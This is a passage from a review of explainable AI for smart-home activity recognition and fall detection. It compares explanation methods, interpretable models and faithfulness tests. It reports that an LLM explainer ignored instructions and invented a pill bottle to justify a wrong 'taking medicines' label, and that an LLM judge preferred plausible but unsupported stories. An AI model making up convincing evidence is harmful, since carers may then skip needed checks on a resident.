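The template describes long activities poorly. When the woman took a bath, LIME gave the bathroom motion sensor high scores for many minutes in a row, but the sentence could include only single minutes. Das and colleagues therefore built LIME+, which also reports how long a sensor's influence lasted. This would be important for the 03:10 alert, because 50 minutes of movement in the bathroom would interest an operator far more than "Movement in the bathroom at 02:41".

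### Anchors

Das and colleagues also used Anchors, a method that searches for a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to produce the model's output almost regardless of the rest of the input. To test a candidate rule A, a program makes many altered copies z of the original case x and runs the model f on them. It then computes

$$\text{prec}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big), \qquad \text{cov}(A) = P\big(z \text{ satisfies } A\big)$$

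Precision is the share of copies satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original. Coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy the rule. As Kundu and colleagues set out, the method picks the rule with the highest coverage among those that meet a precision threshold τ:

$$\max_A \ \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The program can only estimate a rule's precision from a sample of copies, so δ sets the allowed risk that the chosen rule's true precision is below τ.

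In the example from the previous section, the alarm score was 0.90 with both signals, 0.40 with the wrist jolt alone, 0.30 with the bathroom movement alone and 0.10 with neither. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5 and each signal is present in half of the copies, independently of the other.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Bathroom movement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
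| Wrist jolt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bathroom movement and wrist jolt | 1.00 | 0.25 |

If τ is 0.95, only the rule with both signals qualifies. Adding a condition about the front door would reduce coverage without improving precision, so the method leaves it out. The operator can infer that neither signal was enough alone, because the method would otherwise have chosen a shorter rule. She could not have learned this from the SHAP scores of 0.35 and 0.45.

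An anchor's precision, unlike a fall detector's, concerns only the model's output. A rule with a precision of 1.00 means that the model always raises an alarm when the rule's conditions are met, even if every one of those alarms is false.

Anchors often contain conditions about events that did not happen. One explanation for "sleep" was based on a lack of movement in the living room, near the pantry and in the hallway, which would be equally true if the woman had gone out. Das and colleagues also kept only the first three conditions of longer rules. A shortened rule may no longer reach the precision threshold, and readers of the explanation cannot tell that a condition is missing.

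### Which sentences made sense

To compare the methods, Das and colleagues listed the sensors near where each activity usually takes place. They counted an explanation as accurate if it cited at least one sensor on the list for the labelled activity. By this measure, SHAP's explanations were accurate in 92.2% of cases, Anchors' in 87.4% and LIME's in 64.1%. On a desktop computer, LIME took about six seconds per explanation, while SHAP and Anchors took about 12 minutes. With SHAP or Anchors, the operator would have received the explanation for the 03:10 alert at about 03:22.

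"Accurate" is misleading here. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether an explanation was credible, and that a credible explanation may not capture how the network works. A correct explanation can even fail the test. One LIME explanation for "sleep" cited low temperatures near the kitchen and bathroom and failed, but homes often cool at night, so the network may well have used the thermostats to recognise sleep. An engineer would want to know that, because a network that relies on low temperatures may fail in summer.

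#### The user study

Das and colleagues then recruited 144 people, with an average age of 38, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants played a remote caregiver for Pat, an older person with dementia. For each of up to eight activities, they saw five statements in random order: one explanation from each of the four methods, and the bare label, such as "The activity is 'bathing'". Twelve people judged each of the 93 activities. All the labels were correct, and all the explanations had passed the credibility test.

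Participants preferred an explanation to the bare label 84.3% of the time, but four of the five statements were explanations, so random choices would have favoured an explanation 80% of the time. This headline result is therefore much weaker evidence of a preference for explanations than it appears.

Participants rated all four kinds of explanation as justifying the label better than the label alone did. SHAP and Anchors also made them more confident that the home could track Pat. However, participants were less inclined to believe the label was correct when they read a LIME or LIME+ explanation than when they saw the label alone, and SHAP did no better than the label alone at convincing them it was correct. One of the confusing LIME sentences explained "cooking" by a high temperature near the kitchen followed by a moderate one near the bathroom.

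Participants also preferred LIME+ to plain LIME, although both listed the same sensors. Carers apparently find durations useful, and a supplier can easily add them to any template.

Every label was correct, so the study could not test whether a sentence helps carers notice mistakes, which they would often have to do with this network. The participants were also only imagining that they cared for Pat, and trusting the system too much had no consequences for anyone.

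### Sensor data drawn as pictures

A group at the University of Milan has worked on this problem for several years. Its paper *DeXAR* (Arrotta, Civitarese and Bettini, 2022) turned sensor data into images to use convolutional networks and explanation methods designed for photographs. Each row of an image stands for a named state, such as "sitting on a dining chair" or "in the kitchen", and each column for a second. A cell is white if the state was true at that moment. Further rows show which activities the person had recently finished.

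A heat map over such an image is easy to put into words because every row has a name. The program lists the states that were important for the label and adds simple remarks about timing. In tests on two data sets, users gave the highest ratings to explanations from a prototype network, which learns typical examples of each activity and classifies new data by its resemblance to them.

DeXAR explains windows of only a few seconds. If a woman cooks lasagne from 11:00 to 12:30 and the system produces a label every 30 seconds, her carer gets 180 explanations of one meal. Arrotta, Civitarese and colleagues, in *Explaining Human Activities Instances Using Deep Learning Classifiers*, therefore developed DeXAR++, which merges them. It groups consecutive windows that have the same label and drops groups with too few confident predictions. For n windows of w seconds that overlap by a fraction v, the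 group lasts

$$w + w(1 - v)(n - 1)$$

seconds. Ten windows of 12 seconds with 75% overlap, for example, cover 39 seconds. The program lines up the heat maps, takes the highest relevance that any window gave to each state at each second, and deletes values below a threshold. The carer gets one sentence and a simple chart of what happened when.

A drawback of taking the highest value is that a state can appear in the explanation of the whole meal because it mattered in a single window, even if it had almost no weight in the other 179 windows.

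#### Sensible explanations of wrong labels

The researchers tested DeXAR++ on recordings of 12 people who carried out 13 everyday activities in a home with sensors. With the prototype network, 88.7% of the merged activities were correct. They also scored the explanations automatically, using a list of which states common sense connects with which activities. "Television on", for example, supports "watching TV" but not "preparing a cold meal". On a scale from 0 to 1, the score amounts to

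$$\frac{R_{\text{sensible}}}{R_{\text{sensible}} + R_{\text{other}}}$$

where R is the total relevance of the states in each group. The prototype network scored 0.96, LIME 0.85 and Grad-CAM 0.80.

Explanations of wrong labels scored lower than explanations of correct ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the measure was good. For the prototype network, though, the difference was small, with 0.91 for wrong labels and 0.97 for correct ones. Even when the network chose the wrong activity, its explanation mostly cited states that made sense for the activity it chose, so a carer would have little reason to doubt the explanation.

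About 600 people signed up for the user study on Mechanical Turk, but the researchers kept only 121 after checking for bots and random answers. The participants used a scale of 1 to 5 to grade explanations of correctly recognised activities. They again preferred the prototype network and liked Grad-CAM least. Grades for DeXAR++ looked higher than those for DeXAR, but Arrotta and colleagues caution that different people rated the two systems. Only 13% of the participants were in the oldest group, aged about 50 and over. The researchers left a study with clinicians for later.

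### The home as a graph

The order of events can matter more than the events themselves. Someone who opens the front door and then triggers the hall sensor has probably come home, while the reverse order suggests that she has left. *GNN-XAR* (Fiori, Mor and colleagues, 2025) captures this order by representing each six-minute window as a graph. Each node stands for an event, such as a cupboard opening, or for a period of movement in one place. Arrows connect earlier nodes to later ones and are labelled with the time between them. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, then assigns an activity to the whole graph.

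The researchers adapted an existing method, GNNExplainer, to explain a label. It weakens the arrows by different amounts and searches for a small part of the graph from which the network would still give the same label. Results vary between runs, so the program averages several runs. It then keeps the group of nodes and arrows with the highest scores, finds the longest path through them and turns that path into a sentence. One example explains "preparing a meal" by the fact that Bob was near the fridge and then opened it multiple times.

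The researchers tested GNN-XAR on the CASAS home called Milan and on a second one, Aruba, where another woman lived. Its F1 was 0.81 for Milan and 0.92 for Aruba, compared with 0.77 and 0.90 for a version of DeXAR. The largest gains were for leaving and entering home, activities in which the order of events matters. In the Milan home, F1 for leaving home rose from 0.46 to 0.74.

Fiori and colleagues used a large language model (LLM) instead of people to judge the explanations. The group had described this method in *Using Large Language Models to Compare Explainable Models* (2024) and found that it agreed with user surveys. The LLM compared the explanations from GNN-XAR and DeXAR for the same window and picked GNN-XAR's as better 80% of the time for Milan and 69% for Aruba, again only for correct labels.

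These percentages may not mean much. In one comparison for "leaving home", the LLM chose the GNN-XAR sentence because Bob had approached the hall several times before going to the front door. Its justification was that people gather their belongings or check for keys before they go out, but no sensor had recorded keys or belongings. The LLM chose the sentence that told the more plausible story, without any evidence of what the network had relied on.

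The longest path can also give a false account of what happened. DeXAR's explanations did best for sleep in the Aruba home, which the researchers attributed to the many bedroom sensors. A sleeper who turns over may trigger several of them, and the explanation then reads as if she had walked from one place to another. A daughter reading this could easily conclude that her mother wanders at night.

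Graph explanations have a clearer use for developers. *Know Thy Neighbors* (2023) describes an earlier graph model of the same Milan home. When the model chose the wrong label, it had often given high weight to the wrong sensors. For example, it often chose the wrong label when the woman left home, and in those cases two hallway sensors had the highest weights. The developers used such findings to decide how to change the model's training.

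### Explanations written by a language model

Templates produce stiff sentences, and somebody has to write new templates for every new sensor or activity. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, the Milan group (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM could do this work. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, in two ways.

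In the first system, called LLMe2e, the LLM receives a description of the home and a timestamped list of what the sensors recorded in a short window. It reasons step by step, names the activity and writes a short explanation. It needs no training data from the home. In the second system, called LLMExplainer, DeXAR chooses the activity and picks out the most important states, and the LLM only turns them into prose.

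The researchers tested both on the 12-person recordings they had used for DeXAR++ and on data from two other homes. They could therefore compare the LLM's recognition with that of DeXAR, which had been trained on part of each data set.

| Data | DeXAR, F1 | LLMe2e, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people in one home | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Home A | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Home B | 0.72 | 0.75 |

These averages are good for a system without training data, but scores for some activities were low. F1 for taking medicines, which a care service would particularly want to monitor, was only 0.29 for LLMe2e and 0.43 for DeXAR. LLMe2e also scored only 0.23 for setting the table, which it often confused with clearing the table or preparing food.

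The approach depends on sensors that show what a person is using. Nearly all the sensors in Milan, one of the CASAS homes, detect only movement. In one window from that home, the woman was working, but GPT-4o listed movements near the fridge, stove, desk and piano and wrongly described her as busy in the kitchen. A newer model might do better, but movement near a stove would still be ambiguous.

#### Convincing accounts of mistakes

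For the user study, the researchers recruited 366 people and kept 247 after attention checks. Only 4% were over 50. Participants rated explanations of correct labels on a five-point scale. They liked LLMExplainer best, LLMe2e slightly less and DeXAR's templates least. LLMExplainer and DeXAR used the same sensor evidence, so the difference between their ratings came from the wording alone.

The wording of an explanation becomes a problem when the activity label is wrong. In one case a person was watching television, but DeXAR labelled the activity "taking medicines". Its template cited hand gestures and presence in the dining room, weak evidence that a carer might well question. LLMExplainer used the same two facts to suggest that the person was handling "a medicine bottle or a pill", and added that people often take medicines in dining rooms. No sensor had detected a bottle or a pill, and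 the researchers had told the LLM not to add inferences that the data did not directly support.

In a monitoring service, this could do real harm, and the clumsy template would be safer. A daughter who reads that her mother has probably handled a pill bottle may not ring to remind her to take her tablets.

LLMe2e wrote shorter and less persuasive accounts of its mistakes. The researchers think this is because it had access to the full sensor data and had made the decision itself. They suggest giving LLMExplainer the full data too, or having a second LLM check each claim against the sensor records. Either change would help remove the imaginary pill bottle but would not show whether the explanation matches what DeXAR's network did, because an LLM can write a fluent account of a model without access to its internal workings.

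#### Cost, privacy and later work

LLMe2e cost 0.85 cents per window at the prices of the time. With a new window every 3.2 seconds, continuous monitoring of one home came to about 230 dollars a day. Prices have since fallen steeply. A service could also call the LLM only when there is an alert to explain. Even at the old price, a dozen alerts would have cost about ten cents.

Privacy is harder to fix, because the supplier has to send another company records of when a resident sleeps, showers and goes out. *Thou Shalt Not Prompt* (2025) objects that such systems depend entirely on a service outside the home. It proposes using a language model to compare descriptions of sensor data with descriptions of activities, without prompting an LLM for the answer. *Knowledge Graph-Guided Temporal Behavior Interpretation with a Local LLM Agent* (2026) keeps an LLM but runs it locally and connects it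 to a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts about the home. The paper argues that without this context, an LLM may focus on one small change in the data and produce an unstable or poorly supported explanation.

*X-BCD* (Civitarese and Bettini, 2026) addresses routines rather than single activities. It looks for points when a person's habits change and describes how routines become simpler or more fragmented. Such descriptions would suit the social worker who has to judge six months of apparent decline, since no single alert explains a trend. However, they do not establish why a routine changed. The evaluation so far is preliminary; it used long-term data from patients with mild cognitive impairment and included expert assessments.

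### Counterfactuals

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered input x′ that gives the desired output, stays close to the original x and changes few things. Kundu and colleagues describe a version by AbdelRaouf and colleagues for wearable sensors, which minimises

$$\alpha\,|f(x') - y_{\text{target}}| + \beta \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2 + \gamma \sum_i \mathbb{1}(x_i \neq x'_i)$$

The first term measures how far the new output is from the target, the second how far the inputs have moved, and the third how many inputs have changed. The developer chooses the weights α, β and γ. A genetic algorithm carries out the search by repeatedly altering and recombining the best candidates so far.

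Suppose three different changes would each bring the 03:10 score just below the alarm threshold, so that the first term is about the same for all of them. Minutes and units of g are not comparable, so we divide each change by a typical spread, here 20 minutes and 0.8 g. With β = 1, the other two terms add up as follows:

| Change | Distance | Inputs changed | Total, γ = 0.1 | Total, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
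| Bathroom movement lasts 40 minutes instead of 50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 | **0.45** |
| Jolt of 2.2 g instead of 3.0 g | 1.00 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 45 minutes and a jolt of 2.8 g | 0.125 | 2 | **0.325** | 0.525 |

The resident reads about the ten minutes if γ is 0.2, and about two smaller changes if γ is 0.1. Both statements are true of the model, and which one she sees depends on the supplier's settings.

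#### Changes that are impossible or useless

The smallest change that would have prevented an alert may be of no use to the person who receives the explanation. If a woman stayed in the bathroom because of a stomach bug, she could not have left ten minutes earlier. If she fell, it does not help her to learn that a softer landing would have prevented the alert. And if the model takes the time of day into account, the explanation may be that the same events at 15:10 would not have caused an alert.

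*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) addresses part of this problem for homes and offices that run on fixed rules. Its program first checks whether the user can control a change, and generally discards changes that depend on the time or the weather. It also rejects explanations that need more than three changes. It then ranks the rest by how few changes they need, how recent and unusual the relevant events were, and how much else in the home would change.

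The example of Alice's lamp shows how hard it is to define a useful explanation. Alice walks into her living room, wants it dark and finds the lamp on. The program rules out explanations based on sunny weather or an earlier hour, and instead tells her that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. Alice could act on this by leaving, but that wouldn't help her because she wants to be in the room.

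In assisted living, a what-if explanation could suggest a change that is possible but dangerous. For example, a resident could avoid night-time alerts by leaving her wrist sensor on the bedside table. A search for small, controllable changes might well find this one, although leaving the sensor off would defeat the purpose of the system. Suppliers therefore need a list of changes that the program must never suggest, and a care professional should help write it.

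An explanation should still include some factors the resident cannot control. She cannot change the time of day, but if she learns that the model treats a bathroom visit differently at night, she can object that her water tablets make her get up.

With raw signals, the change may be physically impossible. A program can lower a fall detector's score by altering a few of the 300 readings in a window, and create a trace that no wrist movement could produce. *GenFacts* (2025) reports tests on radar recordings of gestures and on traces of handwritten letters, and concludes that measures of closeness alone are not enough to judge a counterfactual. Its method generates alternatives that resemble real recordings.

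#### Who prefers them

Trapp and colleagues compared counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations in a study of 17 people recruited through personal contacts. Participants looked at six illustrated scenes in which a home or office did something unexpected, and ranked the two explanations and the option of having none. They preferred neither type overall. On a five-point scale, they rated the language of causal explanations much higher than that of counterfactuals (4.24 against 2.94), but the content of counterfactuals only slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the system did.

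The sample is tiny, and the systems used readable rules, not a neural network. Still, the pattern suggests giving the operator a plain "because" sentence at 03:10 and saving the counterfactual for the next morning, when the resident and her daughter may want to adjust the settings.

Counterfactuals can also explain why nothing happened, which Trapp and colleagues treat as a separate case. After a missed fall, a care home can ask what would have triggered an alert. If the answer is that the jolt would have had to reach 2.5 g, the nurses know that the detector may miss other soft falls too.

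## Models built to be readable, and whether they cost accuracy

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals all come from a separate procedure that developers run on an opaque model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when decisions seriously affect people, developers should instead build interpretable models, which don't need a second procedure to explain them.

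### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin's case rests partly on the claim that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

An explanation model that matched every output of the original could still misdescribe how the original works, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary American tool for predicting reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. An explanation of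 a fall detector might similarly attribute its output to the time of night even though the detector had responded to movement in the bathroom.

She also claims that accuracy rarely requires an opaque model. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from a Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well. Her explanation is plausible but unproven. She argues that with a limited amount of data, many different models usually come close to the best accuracy, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple.

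Kundu and colleagues make the usual objection to readable models, writing that linear classifiers and decision trees lack the expressive power to model realistic activity data. Rudin partly agrees. She finds that the choice of algorithm makes little difference to accuracy when the inputs are already meaningful, such as a person's age, but that it does matter for raw inputs such as pixels and sound files. An accelerometer trace is much closer to the raw inputs, so the dispute in monitoring is about whether developers can convert the signal into meaningful features without losing too much information.

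### Trees and sums

Suppose a physiotherapist has already measured a resident's walking speed, counted her medicines and asked about earlier falls. A decision tree can then predict her risk through a few yes-or-no questions. One way to keep the tree short is to choose the one that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training errors}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size}$$

where n is the number of training cases and size is, for example, the number of end points, or leaves. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth adding. A tree with 14 leaves that misclassifies 20% of people gets 0.34, while one with five leaves that misclassifies 23% gets 0.28, so the method picks the smaller tree. Finding the best tree is a hard computational problem, which is one reason why developers often don't try.

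An additive model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A reader can see what each input contributed, but a plain sum cannot represent the extra effect of two inputs occurring together. For the 03:10 alert, adding the two signals' separate effects to the base score would give 0.60, compared with the model's 0.90. The developer would have to add a term for the combination or use a decision tree.

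#### What the fall-risk studies found

Samdani and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of future fall risk, which offer the best test of interpretable models on older people. Five used interpretable models, such as decision trees and weighted sums. Another five combined an opaque model with an interpretable element or explanation method, and one used only an opaque model made up of many decision trees.

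The interpretable models were right in 65% to 92% of cases and the purely opaque one in 67% to 70%. A neural network that learned from raw ankle-sensor signals had the highest accuracy, 98.9%, but it detected moments of lost balance in short laboratory recordings, which is much easier than predicting who will fall in the coming months. On comparable tasks, Samdani and colleagues give accuracies of 65% to 84% for the interpretable models and 67% to 77% for the more complex ones.

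Overlapping ranges from different studies are weak evidence, because the studies had different participants and defined fall risk differently. Comparisons on the same data are more useful, and the review describes three:

- Fong and colleagues' decision tree reached 77% to 89%, against 55% to 84% for versions of a random forest, which combines many trees.
- Wang and colleagues' weighted sum matched or beat three other standard methods, with an accuracy of about 80%.
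- Makino and colleagues' tree, with 14 nodes and six clinical inputs, beat logistic regression in a group of more than 2,500 older people.

Logistic regression is itself a readable model, so the last result doesn't show whether readability reduces accuracy. None of the three comparisons included a deep network. Samdani and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not measurably reduce accuracy, but these studies can't establish that. They do show that a simple model can perform about as well as more complicated conventional models when the inputs are a few clinical measurements.

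It is also unclear how well any of these models would work at other sites, because they were not tested there. The reviewers rated the analysis in all 11 studies as having a high risk of bias. A readable model at least lets a clinician see some of the uncertainty. For example, the cutoff for the Timed Up and Go test ranged from 9.7 to 18 seconds across the studies. A physiotherapist who sees 9.7 seconds in a decision tree can object that nearly all her residents are slower.

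### Hand-made features and raw signals

Developers can first convert a raw signal into features that people can name, such as how often the signal crosses its average or how much energy it has at each frequency. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Anchors for Time-Series Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, gave such features to a random forest and compared it with 15 deep models on five public datasets of wearable recordings. They also tested their own network, TCNet, which computes similar features and adjusts them to each window of data. The scores below are F1 percentages averaged over all activities.

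| Data | Random forest on named features | Best of the deep models | TCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC-HAD, everyday activities | 57.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| UCI-HAR, phone worn at the waist | 92.6 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Daphnet, freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease | 76.9 | 80.3 | 85.1 |
| MHealth, physical activities | 89.6 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| PAMAP2, physical activities | 89.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |

The best deep model beat the forest by 2.4 to 3.8 points. This comparison favours deep learning because the best model is chosen after the results are known, and four different models won on the five data sets. A developer who had to choose one in advance would often have got worse results than with the forest, which beat most of the deep models on four of the five data sets. Similarly, in Aderinola and colleagues' tests on real falls, QUANT, which also combines summary statistics with many trees, did better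 than the deep network.

The differences are small for such limited tests. The PAMAP2 scores come from one test subject and the USC-HAD scores from two. Yao and colleagues say they never tested on people from the training data, but their list of Daphnet recordings shows that two of the three test patients were also in the training set.

A forest of 300 trees, each up to 20 levels deep, isn't readable even if every feature has a name. TCNet keeps the named features visible for longer than an ordinary network but then passes them through further layers. These results suggest that named features preserve most of the useful information in a signal. They don't show how much accuracy a care provider would lose by replacing the forest with a single tree that a nurse could follow.

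### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck adds a readable step inside a neural network. *Concept Bottleneck Models (2020)* describes a network that first predicts concepts chosen by people, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. On the paper's tasks, such models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and users could change the final output by correcting a wrong concept.

*X-CHAR* (Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) adapted this design to activities, where the order of events matters. Kundu and colleagues illustrate it with "open fridge" and "pour water" as parts of a larger activity. The X-CHAR tests never combined these two concepts because they come from different data sets. An example from the tests is "having a drink", which was made up of "take glass", "pour water" and "drink".

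The data on nursing are closer to assisted living. Eight people carried out care tasks while wearing an accelerometer, and X-CHAR had six concepts: checking vital signs, collecting blood, measuring blood glucose, connecting a drip, oral care and cleaning the patient. Suppose a nurse checks a patient's vital signs, collects blood, connects a drip and checks the vital signs again. X-CHAR processes the recording as follows:

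1. Convolutional layers extract patterns from the acceleration signal.
2. The bottleneck gives each concept a probability at each moment. It can also choose "blank" for movement that matches none of them.
3. A classifier uses these probabilities to choose one of five activities, here "safe drip procedure".
4. For the explanation, a decoder merges repeats, removes blanks and reports the most probable sequence: vital signs, blood collection, drip, vital signs.

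To train the bottleneck, annotators only need to list the concepts in order, without start and end times. The training method adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which that order could fit the recording:

$$p(C \mid X) = \sum_{a} \prod_{t} p_t(a_t \mid X)$$

Here X is the recording, C is the sequence of concepts, and each a is one way of assigning a concept or a blank to every moment t. Take a recording with just three moments and the sequence "drip, vital signs":

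| Moment | Drip | Vital signs | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The most probable assignment is drip, blank, vital signs, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256. Four other assignments reduce to the right sequence, and the probabilities of all five add up to 0.688. Training adjusts the network to increase this total.

X-CHAR also searches its training data for the most similar sequence with a different label. If it labels "oral care, clean patient, blood glucose" as unsanitary, it can show that swapping the last two steps would have changed the label to ordinary patient cleaning. A nurse can act on that far more easily than on a heat map of her wrist movements.

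#### A misread concept and a missing one

If the bottleneck fails to detect the second check of vital signs, the sequence becomes "vital signs, blood collection, drip", which defines an unsafe procedure in the nursing data. A ward manager who reads the sequence can see which step is missing, ask the nurse about it and correct the record, whereas an opaque network would have shown her only the label "unsafe".

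Now suppose the nurse cleans the patient, washes her hands and then measures blood glucose. X-CHAR has no concept for hand washing in this data set, so it detects cleaning followed by a blood test and labels the work unsanitary. The manager can't correct this, because every concept in the sequence is right. The developers would have to collect and label examples of hand washing and retrain the model.

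In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured both problems with pictures of fictional robots of two types. They wrote the rule that determines the type, so they knew exactly which concepts mattered. An ordinary opaque network reached 88%.

| Concepts available to the bottleneck | Accuracy without corrections | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 84.5% | 92.0% |
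| Some foot shapes missing | 77.6% | 85.7% |

Corrections made the bottleneck model more accurate than the opaque network when it had the full set of concepts, but with the incomplete set it remained less accurate even after perfect corrections. In that case, its predictions were correct for 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with foot shapes absent from training.

The people who make corrections also make mistakes. A simulated expert who judged 80% of concepts correctly raised the first model's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% by checking at most one doubtful concept per robot. When the same expert checked all the doubtful concepts, accuracy rose only to 86.0%. A monitoring service would probably do better to ask an operator about the most doubtful step than about the whole sequence.

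Errors also accumulate in long activities. If a detector recognises each step correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five steps of an activity right only 59% of the time.

#### The price of the bottleneck

Jeyakumar and colleagues tested their network with and without the bottleneck, and also a version in which they trained the concept detector and the classifier separately. These are the F1 scores for the final activity:

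| Data | X-CHAR | Without bottleneck | Parts trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.927 |
| Opportunity, household activities | 0.836 | 0.838 | 0.796 |
| Restaurant sounds | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.927 |

The researchers conclude from the first two columns that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. But they built the nursing and restaurant activities by joining short recordings so that the order of the concepts determined the label, and activities in a real home are less orderly.

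Opportunity is the only one of the three datasets that they did not assemble in this way, and on it X-CHAR's concepts were right only 67% of the time. Correcting a sequence of concepts would take about one and a half changes on average. Yet the final labels were nearly as good as without the bottleneck. One possible reason is leakage, where a classifier uses information hidden in the exact probabilities of the concepts. For instance, the classifier might treat probabilities of 0.31 and 0.35 for "drink" differently, although a user sees the same word in both cases.

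Skirzyński and colleagues found leakage in bottlenecks trained on software-labelled concepts. In one bottleneck, replacing every predicted concept with the true one lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. X-CHAR's classifier also uses probabilities, so it may have the same problem. The version with separately trained parts gives its detector less opportunity to pass on hidden information, but it scores about four to six points lower, partly because its concepts were less accurate.

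### Classifying by resemblance

DeXAR's best-rated explanations came from a prototype network, which classifies a new case by its resemblance to typical examples. Rudin describes a prototype network that identifies a bird by matching its head, throat and feathers to parts of training photographs. The network computes the label from these matches.

Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *ProtoTSNet*, extend the principle to recordings from several sensors. A prototype is a short stretch of a training recording, such as a jolt followed by stillness. The network encodes both the prototype and the new recording as rows of numbers and slides the prototype along the recording. At each position it measures the distance d between the two, and it keeps the best match:

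$$\text{similarity} = \max_{\text{positions}} \log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a distance of 3 scores 0.11, so only close matches contribute much. A final layer computes a weighted sum of the similarities for each activity. The operator could then learn that half a second of the 03:10 recording closely resembled part of an earlier fall.

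In tests on 30 public data sets, ProtoTSNet performed best among the models with built-in explanations and was competitive with opaque ones. Małkus and colleagues reran the code for competing models and could not reproduce the published performance of two of them. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons that copy competing models' results from earlier papers.

Prototype networks are only partly readable, because an opaque encoder determines what counts as similar. It can treat two traces as similar even if they look quite different to a nurse, who probably couldn't judge acceleration traces anyway. The supplier could help by attaching a note to each prototype describing the original event, such as "slid from the edge of the bed".

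### When readability costs accuracy

The 2019 guidelines' warning that more explainability may mean less accuracy is too general. Little evidence supports it when staff have already measured the inputs, as in fall-risk assessment. It is more plausible for raw movement signals, although the best deep models outperformed models using named features by only a few points.

Readable models are hardest to build for video. A short list of important pixels would make no sense as a model of a fall, as Rudin acknowledges for images generally. A model could use concepts instead, but only if the network can detect them, and in the robot pictures the detectors recognised knees no better than chance. Developers could use a network to locate a resident's joints and then apply readable rules to their positions, but errors from the opaque network would carry over into the results. Rudin reports that prototype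 networks for photographs are roughly as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on. Care providers would need the same comparison on footage of older people, in poor light and with furniture in the way.

Readable structure can also improve performance. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check completed Sudoku boards and pass doubtful ones to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the rest. A concept bottleneck that checked each row, column and block separately could decide 80% of the boards itself, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. Sudoku suits this design unusually well because every condition is known, but a hygiene protocol with fixed steps has a similar structure.

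In Rudin's work on electrical faults in New York, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them. A single comparison on fixed data does not measure this gain.

Rudin proposes that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A council buying fall detectors could already require this in its contract. If the supplier's network detected 90 of 100 real falls and its best readable model detected 87 with the same number of false alarms, the council could decide whether detecting three more falls justified using alerts that nobody can explain.

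## Whether an explanation matches what the model did

A supplier of an opaque fall detector can still offer the council a tool that explains the detector's alerts. Before relying on the tool, the council should ask whether its explanations match what the detector did. Researchers test explanations for faithfulness, which is how well they reflect what the model relied on, and for stability, which is how similar they remain across similar inputs or repeated runs.

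An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. For example, the explanation that attributed sleep in the Milan home to low kitchen temperatures was implausible but may have been faithful. The common-sense score that Arrotta and colleagues used for DeXAR++ measured plausibility, so it stayed high even when the network chose the wrong activity. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

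### Deleting the inputs that scored highest

One test of faithfulness removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output falls. For the 03:10 alert, SHAP gave the wrist signal a score of 0.45 and the bathroom signal 0.35. Replacing the wrist signal with a stand-in lowers the alarm score from 0.90 to 0.30, while replacing only the bathroom signal lowers it to 0.40. The wrist signal causes the larger drop, so SHAP's ranking passes the test.

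When there are hundreds of inputs, researchers alter the k highest-scoring ones together, repeat this many times and average the change in the output f:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x')\big|$$

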